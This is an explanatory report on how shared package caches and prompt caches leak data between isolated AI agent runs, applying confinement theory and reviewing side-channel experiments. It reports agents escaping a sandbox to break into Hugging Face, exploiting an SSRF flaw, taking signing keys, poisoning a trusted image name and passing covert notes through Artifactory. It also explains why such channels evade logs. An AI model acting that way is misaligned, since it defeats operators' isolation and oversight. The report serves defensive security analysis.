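# How shared package caches and repositories leak information between isolated AI workloads

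## How AI sandboxes obtain software, and where tenants meet

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that it uses over many steps to carry out a task. Companies train and test agents on very large numbers of tasks. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from launch to shutdown. Developers usually place each run in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that limits what the code inside it can access. Many runs need software that is not in the sandbox at the start, and the operator often supplies it through a server that many sandboxes share.

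That server is a package cache, which fetches software packages from public sources on request and keeps copies for later requests. An organisation may also have an internal repository, its own store of packages, container images or code, and one product can serve as both. A tenant is a user, customer, job or agent run whose data and actions the operator means to keep apart from those of others on the same system. Sharing a cache creates a security problem because two tenants can affect each other through it even if their sandboxes are sound. One may learn what the other installed, change what the other receives, or leave it a message.

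### What a sandbox separates

Code in a sandbox cannot inspect or stop processes in another sandbox. It writes only to its own file tree, and the operator controls its network traffic through rules set outside the sandbox. The strength of this isolation depends on the type of sandbox. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container reach another. A virtual machine runs its own kernel but uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container.

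*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and evaluates its agents. The training software chooses among four kinds of sandbox. Short stateless jobs, such as compiling a program, run in containers that the platform creates in advance and reuses. Most software-engineering tasks get their own container. Security tasks suit a microVM, which is a pared-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Work that needs a complete operating system, such as Android, uses a full virtual machine. DeepSeek also runs the containers inside virtual machines, so code that escapes a container does not end up on the physical host.

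One unit of the platform has about 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with about 380,000 live at peak. It can create more than 5,000 sandboxes per second, and a single job may request up to 32,000.

OpenAI describes a comparable service in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its "container-as-a-service" platform gave every training or evaluation run a separate container, where the agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied by workload. It intended some runs to have no internet or tools at all, while others needed limited browsing or package access. For the latter, a service called WebCache supplied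 internet content under central rules, and OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a repository product from JFrog, as the package service for its research sandboxes.

### Why runs need packages, and why operators cache them

Most modern programs depend on other people's libraries, so an agent usually needs those libraries before it can build and run a program to repair it or test it for security holes. Huang and colleagues therefore want the environment close enough to a real machine to run unmodified package managers and build tools. DeepSeek prepares much of this software in advance. In one week its containers drew on 11,266 base images and 102,171 task workspaces, each holding a code repository and its dependencies. But agents also install dependencies as they work, because they often don't know what a task requires until they are partway through it.

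Letting each sandbox download directly from public registries would give untrusted code a path to the internet, and the operator would have to police every sandbox's egress (network traffic leaving a sandbox or an organisation's network). OpenAI used internal package mirrors to allow necessary installations while reducing direct external access, and to make the service more reliable.

Reliability matters in reinforcement learning because the training software scores each run and uses the score to adjust the model. If a package server is down, an agent fails a task it could have solved, and the software adjusts the model using a false score. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason to run several instances of auxiliary services, such as package mirrors, behind one network address. Commonjava's *Remote Repositories*, the documentation of another repository manager, Indy, similarly gives insulating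 users from network problems as a reason for caching. Caching also reduces traffic. If 32,000 sandboxes need the same library, a cache can download it once and serve them all from that copy.

DeepSeek restricts which of these services a sandbox may contact. For instance, a request for a sandbox can allow PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and deny npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Small filter programs on the host then check the address, port and protocol of the sandbox's traffic against the list. This keeps a run away from services it does not need, but does not control what it requests from a permitted one, since an ordinary installation and any other request to the same server share the same address, port and protocol.

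### One installation, step by step

An operator can point an agent's Python package installer at Artifactory instead of PyPI. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* distinguishes Artifactory's caching proxy from a strict mirror, which copies a public source in advance. The proxy starts empty and fills only as clients request packages, so its contents are a partial record of those requests.

1. The installer sends a web request that names a repository and the path of a file, with a credential if the server demands one. Nothing in the store has changed yet.

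2. The server derives a cache key, the name or hash under which a cache stores an item and decides whether two requests are the same. RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching*, the standard for caches on the web, requires a key to include at least the request method and the target address. Artifactory's addresses consist of the server, the repository's name and the file's path. No tenant appears in them, so two tenants who use the same repository and request the same file share one stored copy.

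3. If the copy exists (a hit), the server returns it. Even a hit can change stored state. JFrog's *Smart Remote Repositories* explains that Artifactory keeps download statistics, which operators use in deciding what to clean up, so one tenant's downloads may prolong the life of a file that all tenants can fetch. Index files, which list the available versions of a package, follow another rule because they go out of date. The first request after the set period makes the server look for a newer list, and later users of the repository receive the result.

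4. If there is no copy (a miss), the server contacts the public source itself. It uses its own network access and, where the operator has configured them, its own credentials for that source. A source that lacks the file returns "not found", and Artifactory caches this answer as well, for 1,800 seconds by default. For half an hour, then, one tenant's failed request determines how the server treats another tenant's request for the same name.

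5. When the source does have the file, Artifactory saves it and only then passes it on. Indy starts sending the data without waiting for the save to finish, but the outcome for the neighbours is the same: the store has a new item under a name they can request. By default Artifactory keeps that item indefinitely. JFrog advises that retaining the whole cache is generally beneficial because it speeds up downloads, and the traces of earlier users last for the same reason.

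6. The server writes a log entry. A sample line in JFrog's *How to improve a Large Maven Virtual's Performance in 3 Easy Steps* holds the time, the client's network address, the user name, the path, the status, the size of the answer and the duration, in that case 10.8 seconds, because the server had to check every remote source. A tenant would not normally have access to this log. It can time its own requests, though, and a slow answer may mean that nobody had fetched the file before.

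### Permission to install is permission to write

When a package cache fills on demand, installing a package it doesn't yet hold also writes to shared storage. According to JFrog, Artifactory can save the missing file only if the requesting user has the Deploy permission for that repository. Without that permission, the request fails. The server attributes the new file to the requesting user because the remote source cannot count as the uploader.

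The table in JFrog's *Permissions* makes the same distinction. Read covers only files already in the cache, while new packages need the permission now labelled Deploy/Cache. An operator who wants agents to install whatever a task requires must therefore let every agent add to the shared cache. The alternative is to fill the cache beforehand and give agents only Read, but then installations fail if a required package was left out. If other users are still filling the cache, an agent with only Read can also learn about their activity, since a successful download shows that somebody fetched the file earlier.

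JFrog notes that the permission does not let users upload their own files directly into a remote repository's cache. In normal operation, the public source supplies the content, and the client determines only which item arrives and when. This rules out the crudest tampering, but the client still chooses which names to request, and that choice can carry information to anyone who can observe it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that this works in practice. OpenAI's agents created directories in an Artifactory cache with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and other agents read the directories as messages. METR's understanding is that JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to keep users' activity isolated or to stop them communicating.

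The permission model was designed to let administrators decide who may add files. JFrog illustrates the need for it with an "irresponsible user" who downloads an entire large repository and exhausts the disk. The model was not designed to prevent two users of the same repository from noticing each other.

### Reading, altering and communicating

Three failures can follow from a shared store, and they call for different defences. OpenAI reports a case of each from its own research environment:

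- A tenant reads what belongs to another. In July 2026 agents in one evaluation recovered signing-key material that earlier activity had left in a part of the Artifactory cache open to anonymous readers.
- A tenant alters what another receives. An evaluation run got Artifactory to store content from a repository under the agents' control under the name of a trusted container image, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload pulled or ran it.
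- Two tenants communicate when they should not. In May 2026 an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory, asking whoever found it to upload the file.

When one tenant reads or alters another's data, the other tenant is a victim. The usual protections are secrecy against reading and integrity checks against altering. When two tenants communicate, both are willing and each might use only files it is allowed to access, so rules that protect one tenant's data from another may not stop them. Computer scientists call the medium a covert channel if nobody intended it for communication.

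One tenant's request can change what another tenant receives, even without an attack. JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories* describes a limitation for npm packages under certain policy settings, in which several groups of users may receive the version that the first user retrieved. The effect is mild because JFrog's policy check still applies to each group's request.

A package cache can also fail in a way that affects isolation from the internet more than isolation between tenants. The cache makes network requests for clients that have no internet access, and the operator relies on it to contact only approved sources. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to places the user cannot reach directly. An SSRF flaw in a package cache gives clients a way to send traffic out of the sandbox, which the cache was meant to limit.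 OpenAI's agents found and used such a flaw in May 2026.

### Credentials, namespaces and anonymous access

How much tenants can do to each other depends heavily on whether the server can tell them apart. When tenants share a login, the server gives them all the same permissions, and the user name in the log doesn't identify which one did what. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. The agents needed only this credential, and no software flaw, to build their first message board. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads.

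Separate credentials help only if the server attaches different rights to them. Servers commonly do this with namespaces, which are named portions of a store with their own access rules. In Artifactory, an administrator can restrict a permission to certain repositories and to certain paths within them. JFrog gives the example of a user and a group who may read and deploy only under one path of a release repository. An operator could similarly give each agent run or each project its own cache area. With one area per project, a library that ten projects need is stored ten times and downloaded from the public source ten times.

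DeepSeek's platform has its own namespace system. Huang and colleagues describe projects that can contain subprojects, each with its own access policies and quotas, and nobody can grant a permission they do not hold. Projects govern requests to manage the platform, such as creating or deleting a sandbox, but the paper does not describe them as governing the contents of the package mirrors. A well-ordered hierarchy for managing sandboxes is therefore little evidence that tenants are separated inside a service the sandboxes use.

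Anonymous access lets people use repositories without logging in. This is convenient for public packages, but JFrog's *Security Configuration* recommends against it because it may expose existing and future repositories, including any sensitive data in them. Administrators who need it should grant read access to selected repositories only. In version 7.84.3, JFrog removed the anonymous user from two broad default permissions, one of which covered all remote repositories. Refused requests can also leak a little information, because Artifactory's default response to an unauthorised request confirms that the item exists. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to make it return "not found" instead.

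### Isolation is a policy

Tenants should sometimes share information, although the discussion so far assumes they should be separate. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool that lets a model launch a small number of subagents, divide a task among them and collect their findings. If two runs are supposed to solve a test independently, however, sharing findings means the score no longer measures what either agent can do alone.

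A cache cannot detect which of these situations applies, so the operator has to decide which runs count as separate tenants, what may pass between them and through which service, and then set credentials and permissions to match. DeepSeek, for example, says it gives separate accounts to the agents that build task environments and the agents that later work in them, as part of its effort to keep reference answers from passing from the first group to the second.

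## The theory of confinement applied to a package cache

Once an operator has decided what may pass between two runs, they have to find out whether the cache lets anything else through. Researchers began studying this question on time-shared computers in the early 1970s, and their definitions and methods apply to a package cache with little change.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program, which he called a service. Access controls could stop the service from reading anything more, but not from passing the data it had legitimately received to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no sign of it.

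Some of his examples are obvious, such as a service that writes the data to a file in its owner's directory. Less obviously, the service can create a temporary file and the owner can check at intervals whether it exists, or the service can encode a few bits in the bill. If the system refuses to open a file for reading and writing at the same time, even a service that may only read files can send a signal by opening or closing one, because another program can test whether the file is open. With three such files, one for the data and two to synchronize the programs, the service can send a stream of bits. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which changes the speed of another program. That channel is noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the effect is not zero.

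Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for effects like the last one, which nobody intended for transferring information, and put stored data in a separate category. Later authors widened the term. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), counts both storage and timing channels as covert. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored item and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes for the receiver.

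The simplest rule that guarantees confinement is total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking calls to the operating system can leak. He proposed instead that a confined program may call programs the customer trusts not to leak, but that any other program it calls must also be confined. A confined program must also keep no information from one call to the next.

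An operator cannot confine a package cache under these rules, because the cache exists to keep data between requests and, on a miss, it calls a public registry that the operator does not control. The cache therefore has to be trusted software, and someone has to list and block every channel through which it could leak information. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

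When two agent runs exchange notes, they harm the operator whose policy they break, whereas in Lampson's confinement problem the service harms its customer.

### Noninterference

Lampson gave examples of leaks but no test for their absence. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied one. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In a package cache, tenant B must observe the same thing whether or not tenant A acted.

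They model a system as a machine with a set of states. Each command from a user may move the machine to a new state, and a second function gives what each user sees in each state. A history is the sequence of all commands since the machine started, with the user who issued each one. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, has a compact version of the definition. Let w be any history that ends with a request from B, let B(w) be the answer B receives to that request, and let w/A be the same history with all of A's requests deleted. Then A does not interfere with B if

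B(w) = B(w/A) for every such history w.

The definition covers whole histories because a channel can work with a delay, as when A's installation today changes the cache's answer to B tomorrow. Nobody can check every history, but Goguen and Meseguer later proved that checking single steps is enough. Each request from A must leave the system in a state that B cannot distinguish from the previous one, now or through any later requests.

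Suppose A installs a package that the cache does not yet hold, and B then installs the same package. If A's request is deleted from the history, B still receives the same file, but from the public source. If B can see only the file, its observations are the same with or without A's request. They differ if B can time the download, list the cache directory, or read cached files but not add new ones.

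So the result depends on what the analyst includes in B's view. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything the system gives a user, and leave out information that users get in other ways. Their model has no clock, so an analyst who cares about response times has to add them to the output.

One of their examples suggests how a package service could meet the definition. If commands that create or change a certain file must not interfere with a user, and the file did not exist at the start, it must always look absent to that user. A private cache for each tenant works this way, because packages that other tenants fetch always look absent. A collection that the operator assembles beforehand also works, because every package in it always looks present. In a shared cache that fills on demand, a package is absent until someone requests it, and other tenants can see the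 change.

Workload A may be unable to affect workload B while B can affect A, so complete isolation requires noninterference in both directions. Goguen and Meseguer also define a policy under which two groups may communicate only through a named set of commands. The policy holds if deleting all of one group's other commands changes nothing the second group sees. This fits an operator like OpenAI, which wants a model to exchange messages with its subagents through a collaboration tool but not through the package server.

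### A shared resource matrix for a package cache

Noninterference is the goal, and Kemmerer proposed a table for finding where a real system falls short of it. Each row is an attribute of something that users share, and each column is an operation they can perform. The analyst writes R where the operation references the attribute, meaning its result can depend on that attribute, and M where the operation modifies the attribute. An attribute whose row contains both an M and an R may be a channel. Kemmerer gives attributes their own rows because two programs may see different aspects of the same resource. One may learn only that a file is locked, and another only its size.

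The table below is a worked example for a cache that fills on demand, stores failed lookups and lets users list directories. "Request a missing item" means requesting an item that neither the cache nor the public source has. "Create" means making a new entry under a name the tenant chooses. "Availability" means that the server can still answer and has room for new items. The last column lists the operations through which one tenant can affect another.

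| Attribute | Install | Request a missing item | Create | List | Writer → reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File content | R, M | – | M | – | install or create → install |
| Existence of a path | R, M | R | R, M | R | install or create → any |
| Directory listing | M | – | M | R | install or create → list |
| Last-access time | M | – | – | R | install → list |
| Remembered failed lookups | R | R, M | – | – | request a missing item → install, or the same request |
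| Response time | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | any → any |
| Availability | R, M | R | R, M | R | install or create → any |

Kemmerer sets four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. The analyst can read these three from the table. The fourth condition is a way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order, and finding one takes knowledge of the system and some imagination.

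The fourth condition distinguishes two otherwise similar rows. To test whether a path exists, the receiver must already know its name, so the two tenants must agree on the name in advance. A listing reveals names the receiver has never seen, which is why OpenAI's agent could address its note about the protein database file to whoever found it.

File content is mostly an overt channel in Kemmerer's terms, because files are meant to hold data, and ordinary permissions are the right control for it. The other rows concern information about files or about the server, which permissions on content may not cover. These rows matter even when nobody is trying to communicate, because B may learn about A's work from the entries added when A installs what it needs. This is a cache fingerprint, a trace of one tenant's requests that another tenant can read from listings, stored items or response times.

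Kemmerer's method includes a step for finding indirect effects. If an operation references an attribute, the analyst examines every operation that modifies that attribute and checks what else influenced the modification. Artifactory's download statistics can create an indirect effect when operators use them for cleanup. Cleanup deletes files based on earlier downloads, and an installation references whether a file exists. An installation by B can therefore reveal A's earlier downloads even if B cannot see the download dates. To find this effect, the analyst must include operations that tenants never perform themselves, such as cleanup.

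Response time appears in every column of the matrix because all requests use the same server. For a timing channel, Kemmerer also requires that both parties have a clock or other time reference and that the sender can affect how long the receiver waits. Kemmerer's paper applies the matrix method to both storage and timing channels, although *Detecting Covert Channels*, a UT Austin lecture, says it works only for storage channels. The distinction is not sharp, because a file's presence in the cache is stored information that a tenant may read by timing a request. Gligor sees no fundamental difference between the two types in theory.

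Two processes can communicate through the availability of a shared resource when one fills it and the other checks whether it is full. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, about an early time-sharing system, calls this the classic storage channel. In a package cache, the resource could be disk space.

Kemmerer tells analysts to ignore channels between programs that are already allowed to communicate. If an operator gives each project its own cache area and lets the runs within a project share findings, analysts can ignore most of the channels in the table within that area. Response time and availability can still carry information between projects that use the same server.

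### How much a request can carry

Gligor defines the capacity of a channel, in bits per second, as the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows, where N(t) is the number of different transmissions possible in time t. A single request that selects one of N possibilities the receiver can tell apart carries at most log₂ N bits.

A request for a 100-character name from a 64-symbol alphabet carries at most 600 bits, or 75 bytes, because each character carries 6 bits. If the server accepts only requests for 500,000 approved package versions, the limit falls to log₂ 500,000, or about 19 bits. With a fixed snapshot, a request cannot change anything another tenant can see in storage, so there is only one possible result and the request conveys log₂ 1 = 0 bits through storage.

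| What the tenant can choose | Most that one request can carry | Requests needed for a 128-bit key | Spacing that holds the rate to 1 bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form name of 100 characters | 600 bits | 1 | 10 minutes |
| One of 500,000 approved versions | about 19 bits | 7 | 19 seconds |
| Fixed snapshot with no visible state | 0 bits by storage | impossible by storage | none needed |

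A package snapshot prevents tenants from leaking information through stored state only if their requests change nothing that other tenants can read. Visible download counts or last-access times would let one tenant see traces of another's requests. Even if these are hidden, response time and load can still leak information.

The figures for the other two cases are upper limits, and a receiver with limited access may get fewer bits. To get 600 bits from a name, the receiver has to see the name, normally in a listing. Without listings, it can only check one path at a time, and each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If it checks by installing the package, a miss also adds the file to the cache, so the next reader finds it there regardless of what the sender did.

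An approved list also limits the total amount of data a tenant can leak. A tenant can change each version from absent to present only once before the operator clears the cache, so the whole list can hold no more than 500,000 bits, about 62 kilobytes, even if every version starts out absent. Gligor uses the term "transient" for channels that carry a fixed amount of data and then stop working, and advises analysts to take them seriously when the amount is large. 62 kilobytes is enough for about 10,000 words of plain text.

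A channel's capacity depends as much on the speed of its operations as on the number of choices. In the operating system Secure Xenix, one storage channel could carry 47.63 bits per second and another only 0.512, mainly because the second channel's operations took much longer. Other users' activity can reduce capacity by up to about 75 per cent, but Gligor tells analysts to ignore this when they calculate the maximum, since other users may be inactive when somebody uses the channel.

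The US Department of Defense's guidelines at the time let developers ignore channels slower than 0.1 bits per second, but advised them to eliminate faster ones where they could and reduce the rest to 1 bit per second or less. Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies these values. They fit agent runs poorly because a low rate protects large datasets much better than short secrets. At 0.1 bits per second, a 128-bit key takes about 21 minutes to send, and the answer to a yes-or-no test question takes ten seconds.

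### The cache as a confused deputy

The matrix and the capacity calculation cover information that passes between tenants, but not cases where a server does something for a tenant that the tenant has no right to do itself. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

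Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's rights for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, and no way to indicate which it was using. He calls such a program a confused deputy.

A package cache is in the same position. When a client requests a package by name and the cache doesn't have it, the cache fetches and stores it using network access, credentials and write permission that the client lacks. A client could exploit this to make the cache connect to an address outside the approved sources (server-side request forgery) or store the wrong content under a trusted name, which later users would then receive (cache poisoning).

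Hardy objected to fixing the problem by checking the file name, because the compiler would then need a list of every sensitive file, and somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. A cache that blocks a list of forbidden internal addresses has the same weakness. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

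Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. For a package cache, each run could receive references to the sources it may use, and the server would fetch packages using only the rights attached to those references. Hardy had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his company, Key Logic, built an operating system on capabilities. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Artifactory uses the older design of file paths and permission tables.

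Capabilities would not stop every leak, because even a correctly working cache sends the requested name to the public source on a miss. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the source is another user, and the run interferes with it. Lampson's rule would also require the operator to trust or confine the source's program. Only a service that never fetches on demand avoids this leak.

### Intent and cost

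A matrix is the same whether the tenants are hostile, cooperative or indifferent. It can show that two runs could communicate through directory names, but finding out whether an AI agent will think of this, or have a reason to, requires observing it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so a channel doesn't imply a bug that the vendor could patch.

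The analysis can also be wrong about which channels exist. Gligor reports that an automated tool could not prove 68 possible information flows safe in SCOMP, a secure operating system, but only 14 of them led to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and all but one were false. Analysts who work from manuals can miss real channels instead. For one shared variable in Xenix, a matrix based on the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations that source code analysis found. A package cache matrix based on the vendor's documentation is likely to have similar gaps. Closer analysis takes time. A manual study of Secure Xenix's source code took two programmer-years.

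Logs are only a partial substitute. Gligor notes that the same operation may be innocent or part of a covert message, and that senders can encrypt what they pass on. An auditor who sees a run install an unusual package may be unable to tell whether the install carried a message.

Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson, quoted in a Purdue University lecture, that developers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. But closing covert channels, in Lampson's narrower sense of the term, seemed to him to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

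Gligor explains that the penalty is hard to avoid because timing channels will exist as long as programs share processors, memory or the connections between them, whatever the software's specification. Making clocks less exact narrows the channels without closing them, and on a VAX computer it reduced performance by 5 to 6 per cent. A stricter measure is to let programs run at the same time only if they belong to the same security level, but if every waiting program belongs to a different level, all processors except one stand idle. Under this rule, about 2,400 sandboxes would have to take turns on each machine on DeepSeek's platform at peak load if each sandbox were a separate tenant.

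## Experiments on what one user can learn from a shared cache

A resource matrix can show that a cache leaks, but only an experiment can show how much an ordinary user learns from the leak and how often that user would be wrong. Researchers have run such experiments on web browsers, online storage and the services that run AI models. These leaks are usually side channels, in which the person whose activity leaks does nothing to help, unlike the sender in a covert channel.

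### Web caches

A browser keeps copies of the pages and images it downloads so that they load faster the next time. Felten and Schneider (2000), in *Timing Attacks on Web Privacy*, showed that a malicious website could use this to find out whether a visitor had recently viewed an unrelated page. The site measured how long the visitor's browser took to perform certain operations, and a fast result suggested that the browser already held a copy. When a JavaScript program did the timing, the site could be correct more than 90 per cent of the time.

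As with a package cache, requesting a file to test whether a browser has cached it can store the file, which spoils a second test. Bansal, Preibusch and Milic-Frayling avoided this in *Cache Timing Attacks Revisited* by cutting requests off after a time limit. They could make 300 requests per second, and their method worked even against private browsing sessions. It also worked on web proxies, which fetch pages for many people much as a package cache fetches packages.

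Operators can't prevent this by hiding the status messages that many web caches include in each reply to show whether they already had a copy. *Hidden Web Caches Discovery* (2024) describes a way to find caches from response times alone. It reports 1,020 cases open to web cache deception, a flaw that can make a cache store one user's private page where other people can fetch it.

### Storage that keeps one copy of each file

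Online storage companies save space through deduplication, which means keeping one copy of a file when two customers store the same one. Deduplication can also save bandwidth if the customer's software first checks which files the server has and uploads only the missing ones.

Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg (2010), in *Side Channels in Cloud Services*, warned that deduplication across customers has serious privacy implications. A customer who tries to upload a file and sees the software skip the transfer learns that somebody else has already stored it. The customer doesn't need a precise clock, because it is easy to see whether a large file was sent or skipped.

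A customer who knows most of a document can work out the rest by trying every possible version, even though each question requires a complete file and gets only a yes-or-no answer. If only the salary in a standard employment letter is unknown, and there are 1,000 plausible salaries, 1,000 questions are enough. *Security and Deduplication in the Cloud*, the abstract of a talk on this work, lists the retrieval of partly known files among the dangers, along with the risk that malicious software could use deduplication as a covert channel to communicate with whoever controls it.

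In *Proofs of ownership in remote storage systems*, Halevi, Harnik and colleagues identified attacks on client-side deduplication that gave a user access to the files themselves. The server had accepted a short code computed from a file as evidence that the user had the file. The paper's remedy, a proof of ownership, requires the user to prove that they have the whole file.

Pulls (2012), in *(More) Side Channels in Cloud Storage*, found side channels in several public services that advertised themselves as secure and privacy-friendly, and recommended that companies turn off deduplication across users by default. Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Side channels in deduplication*, later formally analysed the trade-off between saving bandwidth and leaking information. If a server skips the upload whenever it already has the file, it saves the most bandwidth but always reveals to the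 uploader whether the file was already stored. Requiring every upload reveals nothing but saves no bandwidth.

### How a stored prompt shortens a reply

Companies that run language models for many customers have a similar reason to share. Much of the work of answering a prompt consists of reading it, and many prompts begin with the same instructions. Prompt caching lets the service read the common part once:

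1. The service divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it needs for everything that follows. It has to do this for the whole prompt before it can produce any of its reply.

2. The service keeps the keys and values in memory. They depend on the token itself and on all the tokens before it, but not on anything after it.

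3. A second prompt arrives, and the service compares its beginning with what it has stored. "List the side effects of aspirin" and "List the side effects of ibuprofen" match until the name of the drug. If the first tokens differ, the service can reuse nothing, even if the rest is identical.

4. The service loads the stored results for the matching part and computes only the remainder.

5. The first token of the reply therefore arrives sooner, and the sender can measure the difference.

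*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the size of the stored results at roughly one megabyte per token, so a 5,000-token set of instructions takes up about five gigabytes. Sharing these results between customers saves memory and time, but it also lets each customer test whether another has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning.

### An audit of 17 providers

In September and early October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether commercial services shared caches in this way (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one of their own accounts, then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from a second account and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed fresh random prompts that no cache could have held. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

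If the service does not share a cache between the two accounts, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues tested this with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let H(t) be the share of possible hits that arrived within time t, and M(t) the same share for the fresh prompts. The test statistic is

D = the largest value of H(t) − M(t) over all t.

They reported caching only when a value of D that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they set a stricter limit when they tested a service in several ways. With 250 timings of each kind, D had to reach about 0.27, which means that at some elapsed time, the share of possible hits that had arrived was about 27 percentage points higher than the share of fresh prompts that had.

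The audit began with a single user repeating an identical prompt, and tested for wider sharing only where it had found caching at the previous level. It detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared a cache among all their users. The table also gives average precision, which measures how well response times separated possible hits from misses. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

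| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | all users | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | all users | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | all users | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | all users | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | all users | 0.78 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | all users | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | all users | 1.00 |
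| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | one organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | one organisation | 0.79 |

The figure for Replicate is based on times reported by the provider's server, and the others on times measured by the user. Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that they shared chat caches within an organisation, so Gu and colleagues did not count this sharing as a vulnerability. They told the providers about the results in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the leak in its embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search.

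The same test also indicated how OpenAI's embedding model processes text, which OpenAI had not published. Prompts with the same beginning but different endings produced cache hits, and such prompts can share stored results only if the model processes each token without using later ones.

Failing to detect caching was weaker evidence than detecting it. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens came from its cache, but the researchers could find no difference in response times even when there were hits. Some providers with no detectable caching may also have had a cache whose effect was too small to measure. The two embedding services were harder to test because the first account had to send its prompt 25 times before the second could detect it. Gu and colleagues suspect that these services spread requests over several servers, each with its own cache.

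In the audit, detecting a prompt was also much easier than reading one. Gu and colleagues considered recovering an unknown prompt one token at a time, but they could not reliably detect a single extra matching token. Repeating a measurement did not help much, because after the first attempt the cache might hold their own guess. Accuracy also fell towards chance as prompts got shorter.

### Recovering a whole prompt

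Wu and colleagues did recover prompts token by token, because they measured the order of the replies rather than their speed. They studied SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. When requests are waiting, SGLang by default serves those with the longest match to the cache first, so that it can reuse stored results before it has to delete them. A correct guess at the next token of another user's prompt lengthens the match by one token, which moves that request ahead of those with wrong guesses. This change in order is much easier to observe than a difference of a few milliseconds in reply time.

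The attacker in this experiment was an ordinary user who knew SGLang's default settings and how the model divides text into tokens. A language model on the attacker's own machine proposed likely next tokens. For simplicity, the researchers assumed it was the same model the service used. They ran the service with Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor and tried to recover prompts from three collections.

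| Prompts | Fully recovered, no prior knowledge | Average guesses | Fully recovered, template known | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 from a prompt marketplace | 56 | 4,843 | 170 | 3,115 |
| 153 that assign the model a role | 120 | 1,502 | 151 | 1,234 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 2,183 | 997 | 948 |

The 95 per cent success rate that the paper reports for attacks without background knowledge includes prompts recovered only in part. More than 90 per cent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but unusual ones could take thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some. An attacker who knew the template of a prompt for a fitness plan needed only 60 guesses to learn the user's sex, age, weight and height. These counts exclude the extra requests that the method needs to make the queue readable.

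The test conditions favoured the attacker. The results in the table come from a service with only one other user. In a separate test with more users, the attack stayed effective up to about 200, but each user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so together they produced less than one request per second. With more users than that, new prompts pushed old ones out of memory too quickly. Wu and colleagues did not test a commercial service, where an attacker's requests might not reach the machine that holds the victim's prompt. However, the attack recovered all 153 role prompts from Llama 3 8B, a newer model that stores less data per token, which leaves room for more guesses before the service deletes the target.

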